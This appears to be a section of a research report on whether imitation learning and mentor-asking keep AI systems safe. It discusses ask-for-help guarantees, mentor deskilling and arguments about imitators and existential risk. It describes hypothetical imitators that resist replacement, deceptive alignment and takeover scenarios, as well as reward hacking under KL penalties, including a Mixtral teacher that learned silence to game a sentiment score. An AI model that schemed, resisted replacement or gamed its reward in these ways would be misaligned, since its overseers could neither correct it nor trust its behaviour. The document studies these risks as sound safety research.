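The 2024 model compares the learner's actions with the mentor's in the same sequence of situations. This leaves out part of the damage, because a bad instruction can lead a controller into traffic that a better one would have avoided. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and then follows their own path. Actions can have permanent effects, nobody resets the system, and the learner has to do the job well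 as well as avoid catastrophe. The learner's shortfall has two parts:

shortfall = (mentor's score on the mentor's path − mentor's score in the learner's situations) + (mentor's score in the learner's situations − learner's score there)

The first part is the loss from ending up in worse situations, as in compounding error, and the second is the loss from choosing worse actions once there. The 2025 paper proves that a method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also limits both parts, so the average shortfall per decision and the rate of asking go to zero as the run gets longer. Its guarantee on asking is also stronger. When ten numbers describe each situation, halving the guaranteed rate takes a run about 4 million times as long, instead of 4 trillion.

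That is still impractical, partly because the learner starts with no records and learns only by asking. The paper suggests that initial data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Operator logs could therefore cover routine situations, and the learner could ask the mentor about the rest.

Systems that pursue a high score instead of copying people can also use a mentor. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proposed an agent that plans for the worst of several plausible worlds and sometimes defers to a mentor. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) propose a simpler design. Real scores lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a large loss, −L, as possible whenever something new happens. If its best expected score falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. With a large enough L, the agent never becomes the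 first to cause an event that a short program could recognise. This protects people only if the mentor never causes the event, and it also rules out beneficial new actions.

No computer can run this agent exactly. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how much earlier an approximate version should hand over to ensure that it does so whenever the exact agent would. The margin is (L + 1) × b, where b is an upper bound on the error in the learned predictions. If L is 10,000 and b is 0.001, the margin is about 10. No score is higher than 1, so the approximate agent would hand over every time.

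### Will the mentor answer in time?

The proofs assume that the mentor answers before the next decision. In a real control room, the system has to ask early enough for someone to notice the request, understand the situation and act, and for the action to take effect.

In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car, even with no emergency. Two airliners flying towards each other would cover the last 5 miles between them in less time than the slowest driver took. People who have only been watching may also need longer to understand what is happening. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies in which people reacted more slowly and detected less after long periods of automation. In one, air traffic controllers passively monitoring recorded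 traffic were poor at detecting conflicts.

Air traffic control can meet this condition if the system keeps aircraft safely separated, which gives a person time to work out what to do. A grid operator can answer a question about a line that will overload in 20 minutes. But in the Iberian blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the disconnections in Granada and the loss of Spain's alternating-current links to its neighbours. An anaesthetist usually has time to answer a question about propofol but may not have time to take over when an airway is blocked.

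Mentors can also be too busy to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in traffic for an answer. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. In Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman calls the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software failure in the cars.

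A low average rate of asking is therefore not enough when many copies of a system share the same mentors. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks once every ten hours and an answer takes one minute. Two people could keep up with the average demand, but if all the cars ask at once, even ten people would need 100 minutes to answer them. A storm could cause a similar surge of requests in a grid control room, as could a radar fault affecting a group of air traffic sectors. Operating theatres are less likely to have the same emergency simultaneously, but one anaesthetist who supervises several machines could receive two urgent requests at once.

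*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies learners that have no mentor and can abstain from acting in unfamiliar situations. Abstaining is useful only if doing nothing is safe. A car that stops in the road can block an ambulance, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. For an anaesthetic pump, someone must decide in advance whether "doing nothing" means stopping the drug or continuing at the last rate.

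### Is the mentor good enough?

All the guarantees for learners that copy a mentor are relative to that mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to use the system. Air traffic controllers probably meet this standard for ordinary conflicts. Anaesthetists probably meet it for routine maintenance of anaesthesia, but almost a quarter of simulated malignant hyperthermia sessions ended without anyone giving the antidote. A learner that recognised this emergency and asked for help could still get the wrong answer. It may be impossible to find a mentor with enough experience of restarting a national grid.

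The mentor's policy must also stay the same. Plaut and colleagues assume one fixed action for each situation, so their model can't represent two anaesthetists who would give different doses to the same patient. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow the demonstrator to choose at random and to change over time, as long as one of the models on the list describes how they do so. A hospital could treat each anaesthetist as a separate mentor, but the learner would then have fewer answers from each. Changes in the job are harder to handle. If a change like Spain's new approach to voltage control made a mentor's earlier answers wrong, a learner that considered those situations familiar would not ask again.

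### Which situations count as similar?

Local generalisation also depends on how engineers measure the similarity between situations. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. Usually they carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure has to treat them as very different. The learner doesn't need to know the whole measure, but it does need a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

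Air traffic control has the most promising measures of how similar two situations are, because its rules define which distances between aircraft matter. Engineers can therefore compare situations by the predicted separation between aircraft. This can distinguish two traffic patterns that look almost identical on a map when the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart vertically in one and at the same height in the other.

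Opening one circuit breaker on a power grid changes a single entry in a list of thousands of breakers, but it can redirect current across a region. Engineers can deal with this by comparing grid states by their simulated line loadings instead of their breaker lists. However, a measure based only on line loadings ignores voltage, so it might have classed the minutes before the Iberian blackout as familiar and safe.

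Anaesthesia is the hardest of the three. Two patients can have the same blood pressure, heart rate and bispectral index when one is bleeding and the other has had too much propofol. If nothing else in the record distinguishes them, the distance between them is zero, and the inequality requires the right treatment for one to be exactly as safe for the other. That is false however large L is. INSPIRE's rounding of the lowest blood pressures creates the same problem.

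### Mentors who are seldom asked

When a learner asks less often, its mentor gets less practice. Suppose an air traffic controller normally gives 60 instructions an hour, and a system takes over and asks her about one instruction in every thousand. She would answer one question about every 17 hours, and it would probably be unusually difficult. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* warns that controllers who mostly monitor automation can lose attention, situational awareness and skill.

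There is little direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence as scarce, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their centres introduced an AI detection tool and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a worrying drop over a few months, but the study was not randomised, and differences between patients or seasons could explain some of it. Managing an emergency is a different skill from detecting growths, and people may forget it faster because they rarely use it.

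A mentor who gets less practice can lose skill. This violates the assumption that the mentor's policy is fixed, and it means that asking fewer questions can make a system more dangerous. Suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions a year and the mentor gives a disastrous answer to one in 10,000, for an average of 0.1 disasters a year. If the learner cuts its questions to 100, but lack of practice raises the mentor's failure rate to one in 500, the average doubles to 0.2.

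Employers can keep mentors in practice by giving them more work than the learner requires. The controllers' study proposes measuring brain activity and eye movements to detect when attention falls, then adjusting the level of automation. A simpler option is to extend the random questions that Plaut, Zhu and Russell use to train their learner. If the system handed the controller one instruction in ten, chosen at random, she would make about six ordinary decisions an hour. She would also need regular simulator sessions for emergencies, since random questions would almost never include one.

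## Does copying people keep a very capable system safe?

A mentor can correct an imitator that knows less than she does. Some researchers worry more about systems too capable for anyone to correct, which might take control from people altogether. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became.

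### The argument from a good copy

The argument has three premises:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating people very poorly, because people do neither. Training discourages this by rewarding the imitator for being hard to tell apart from a person. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a high score, whether or not any person would act that way. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict advanced systems that plan over the long term, without placing the same burden on imitators.

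The argument depends mostly on the third premise. No training record shows a person with a real chance to take over the world, so the premise is about situations the imitator has never met. Low error on held-out records is little evidence about how it would act in them. But most imitation errors make a system clumsy. ALVINN swerved when the ditch moved to the other side of the road, and a system that fails like that will not take over the world. So a convincing objection has to explain how an imitator could go wrong and remain competent.

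The first premise is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. The second premise makes extinction unlikely, since even a tyrant usually wants subjects, but it doesn't make tyranny unlikely.

### Keeping the skill and losing the restraint

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) explains one way copying people could be unsafe. People plan, so a good imitator of their decisions will probably learn something like planning, but it is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or care about a goal only up to a point, while the imitator plans without those limits. Suppose a grid operator plans to the end of her shift, and her imitator learns to plan for the whole future of the grid. On an ordinary night both might make the same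 choices, but only the imitator would have a reason to stop engineers from replacing it next year.

Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small errors in the copy might be harmless, and that engineers could choose models that cannot plan.

Cohen and Hutter answer a version of the argument in which the imitator learns "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that the rule has to fit all the data. Even very thorough people don't take over the world to make sure a task gets done, so records of their behavior are easy to distinguish from perfect planning. A rule that imitates people in most situations and plans perfectly in a few is more complicated than one that always imitates people.

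A commenter on Krueger's post made a similar point about discriminators, which are programs trained to tell an imitator from the real person. If the imitator tried to seize its laboratory by force, even a simple discriminator should detect that the person would not have done so. Krueger replied that he did not expect imitation that good to arrive in time, and that he was worried about the systems people might build in the coming decades.

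Both sides could be right. A near-perfect imitator would copy people's restraint along with their skill, and a crude one would have neither. An imitator in between would be dangerous if it had learned to plan but not when people stop. Nobody has shown whether such a stage exists or how long it would last.

### An agent inside the imitator

Other critics suggest that part of the imitator could develop its own goals. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that accurate prediction might need a component that decides what to think about, and that this component might try to gain control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices would never have affected anything outside the computer before a prediction was finished. The simplest model of its own effects would therefore include only effects within the computation, and it would have no reason to look for ways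 to affect the outside world.

Yudkowsky later added that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A component might work out which emails a person would send to get a computer built without sending them. This reply is weaker if the system's predictions go straight to an email program, although the emails would still be ones a person might have written.

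The best-known version comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on what they call deceptive alignment. In this scenario, the component knows it is in training. It lets the system imitate people well so that training will not change the component, then pursues its own goal once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning. In an imitator, they argue, the component's only job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. That job takes no ability, so training would tend to replace the component with something more useful. They admit that this depends on the network's design, because a component that shares connections with the imitating part would be harder to remove.

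Cohen and Hutter also answer two unusual objections. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter consider this hypothesis more complicated than the one in which the data came straight from a world like ours. Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that treats its own recent output as the start of a story about an AI takeover and continues it. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of their stories would not contain a plan that works. But an imitator that acts out such a story could do a lot of damage before its plan failed.

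### Many people and many copies

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are much less reassured by imitation, although Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. They point out that developers train a language model on text by a huge range of people, some of them malicious, rather than by one carefully chosen person. The wording of a request can lead the model to imitate any of these people.

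Such a system can also be more capable than any one person. It can draw on more knowledge than anyone has, search through far more options with ordinary software and write new tools for itself. Millions of copies of it could exchange information much faster than people can talk. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with these advantages and ordinary human flaws, such as an instinct for self-preservation, could be a serious danger.

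The number of copies matters even if each imitation is perfect. Suppose one person in a million would cause a disaster if given the chance. If a million copies each imitate a different person, chosen at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would cause a disaster if given the chance. If they all imitate the same carefully chosen person, this risk is much smaller, but every copy shares any flaw in that person's judgement.

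Supporters of imitation see speed as an advantage. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster as computers improve, which would produce a very capable safety researcher whom people had good reason to trust. The proposal assumes that a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in a situation no person has been in. A participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* doubted this, arguing that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

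These points mainly weaken the first premise. History shows what people did with one body and a limited working day, so it is poor evidence of what a million fast copies would do. The second premise is weakened less, because copying more people does not make extinction a common human goal.

### How much of current training is imitation?

The safety argument covers systems that only imitate, but the leading AI models do more than that. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a guide to training language models, explains that imitation can teach a model anything people can demonstrate, but not tasks where people can only judge the result. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning.

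Training still starts with a lot of imitation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Most such text doesn't record the situations people faced at work and what they did. But OpenAI also had experienced professionals create examples of real-world knowledge work, which are much closer to demonstrations.

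The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model that operates computers through typed commands. It was trained this way on more than 290 billion tokens before reinforcement learning. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also lists both methods, with rewards based on human and synthetic signals. xAI does not intend the model for high-risk uses, such as autonomous medical decisions, without human oversight and checks by experts in the field.

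AI systems increasingly learn from demonstrations by other programs. OpenAI used three earlier GPT models to generate some of Astra's training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 learned partly by on-policy distillation, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation (2026)*. In this form of interactive imitation, the teacher is a model instead of a person. The student model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each next token.

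Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become a larger part of AI training. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train models, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that pre-training and a second stage focused on science, mathematics and code gave its model MAI-Thinking-1 broad knowledge and skill at prediction, but did not specify how it should behave or enable it to solve long tasks. The model learned how to behave and how to solve long tasks through reinforcement learning. Frontier models therefore still get much of their knowledge by imitating people, but the argument that imitation is safe does not cover the reinforcement learning that teaches them to act on that knowledge.

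### Reward minus a penalty

One compromise is to let the system pursue a high score while penalising it for departing from an imitator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives the standard objective for language models, in which the score usually comes from a reward model trained on people's judgements:

average score − β × KL(new policy ‖ imitator)

The new policy is the system in training, and the imitator is often the same model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

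KL(new policy ‖ imitator) = sum over all actions of (new probability) × log(new probability / imitator's probability)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The method, called KL regularisation, is meant to stop the system from exploiting the reward model's mistakes by doing things the imitator would hardly ever do.

A policy that sometimes takes an action the imitator would never take has an infinite penalty. This is an advantage over some other measures. A rule that only limited how much probability could move between actions, say to 1%, would let the system take such an action once in every 100 runs.

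But an action that is merely rare is surprisingly cheap. Suppose the imitator behaves in a certain way once in 1,000 times, and the new policy always does so. The penalty is

1 × log(1 / 0.001) = 6.9 nats

If the system had to make an equally unlikely choice at each of 200 decisions, the total would be about 1,380 nats, but often only the first choice is unlikely. A person who has begun to act strangely will probably continue, and a good imitator predicts this. Later choices then add almost nothing, so the total can be little more than 6.9 nats. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.007 nats per token, which looks like a very close copy.

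Whether the system pays this price depends on the reward. If it has to choose between the rare behaviour and everything else, the policy with the best total has

new odds of the rare behaviour = imitator's odds × e^(extra score / β)

If β is 0.1 and the rare behaviour earns one extra point, its odds rise about 22,000-fold. A behaviour that the imitator shows 0.1% of the time then appears about 96% of the time. A larger β would prevent this, but it would also limit improvements that people want.

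### When the imitator is unsure

The rare behaviour discussed so far is something people do once in 1,000 times. In the 2024 paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues showed that the penalty can also fail to prevent things people would never do, because the imitator can't be certain that people would never do them.

A policy that stays close to a good imitation of a person can still be far from the person. Suppose a trusted controller never gives a certain dangerous clearance. After 1,000 decisions without it, a cautious imitator might still assign it a probability of about one in 1,000. This imitator is excellent by the usual standard, because its error on each of the controller's real decisions is only about 0.001 nats. But a policy that always gives the dangerous clearance is only 6.9 nats from the imitator, although it is infinitely far from the controller.

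More records help slowly. After a million decisions without the dangerous clearance, the price would be about 13.8 nats, only twice as much for 1,000 times the data. In new situations, more records of the old ones may not help at all. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the demonstrator well, there is another that adds a clause:

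behave in the same way until event E happens for the first time, then get the highest score possible

Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The imitator gives the original more weight only because it is shorter. If the clause adds 10 bits, the longer program gets about 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, as much weight, so switching to it when E happens takes about 6.9 nats. A realistic clause would be longer, and 100 bits would take about 69 nats, but this is still a one-time amount, whatever the system does afterwards.

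On a power grid, E could be the first time the voltage passes a certain level. An event that has already happened can no longer be E, but there are always other simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The departure that engineers can safely allow grows just as slowly.

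The result is about an imitator that no computer can run, and it matters only if getting nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because a sufficiently capable system could secure its reward permanently by taking control of whatever produces that reward.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To find out whether real models have a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The system in training wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the researchers set a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on how far the teacher could stray from it over the whole conversation. They used a limit because they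 had trouble finding a fixed penalty that worked. The reward overwhelmed a weak penalty, and the system learned nothing under a strong one.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send only empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into a 256-token conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was often silent, but not always.

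Under a limit of 10 nats, the system can always do something that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system's behavior differed more from that of real people than from the imitator's. In paired comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

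Lengthening the conversations under the same total limit did not restore normal teaching. Silence was about as common as before with the 10-nat limit and more common with the 20-nat limit, even though the average departure per token had fallen. Engineers who monitor only that average could miss the silence.

The experiment is small and uses an old model, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. It shows that a system can push an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour while incurring little penalty, but not that it would find a dangerous plan in the same way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training (2026)* adds evidence from more ordinary training. It trained a language model to score well with a weaker AI judge, using no KL penalty and then four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model exploited the weaker judge's mistakes to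 a similar degree at every strength. This doesn't test the theory about new situations, but it suggests that the penalty is not a dependable safeguard even in familiar ones.

### A more cautious imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps the penalty and replaces the imitator. They use the conservative imitator described earlier, which never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model of her is among those it considers plausible. Therefore

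KL(new policy ‖ conservative imitator) ≥ KL(new policy ‖ demonstrator)

A policy within 10 nats of the conservative imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never give the dangerous clearance, the conservative imitator assigns it zero probability, so a policy within any finite limit can't give it either. There may be no acceptable action left, and the system then has to stop or ask for help.

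Building a practical version of this imitator is still an unsolved problem, and no leading language model learns this way. Even if someone succeeds, the system will miss some good ideas because no person would have thought of them. Cohen and colleagues hope for performance that is clearly better than a human's and avoids catastrophe, rather than the best possible performance.

The guarantee also covers only what the demonstrator would never do. If she does something once in 1,000 times, making it certain requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, even with a perfect model of her.

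### What the demonstrations must contain

All these approaches assume that people have faced the situations that matter, behaved well in them and left a record. When the records don't cover a situation, an ordinary imitator has to guess, and a conservative one has to ask someone who may never have faced it either. Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal, for example, no grid operator had demonstrated how to stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage.

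When people behave badly, the penalty protects their mistakes. For a system tied to an exact copy of the anaesthetists in the American simulator study,

- always withholding the antidote for malignant hyperthermia, which happened in 23% of sessions, would cost log(1/0.23) = 1.5 nats
- always adjusting the resuscitation drugs correctly for local anaesthetic poisoning, which happened in 7%, would cost log(1/0.07) = 2.7 nats

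The KL penalty is larger for the correct treatment than for the potentially fatal omission, because KL measures how unusual an action is, not how much harm it does. The correct treatment would need a high enough score to offset its larger penalty, so somebody would have to be able to judge the result.

Good behaviour can also go unrecorded. The argument that imitation is safe depends on people's restraint, but an engineer who could have read a colleague's private files and didn't produces no text or log entry. Language models learn from a great deal of writing, including fiction, about people who abused their power, and from far less about the many people who had the chance to and didn't.
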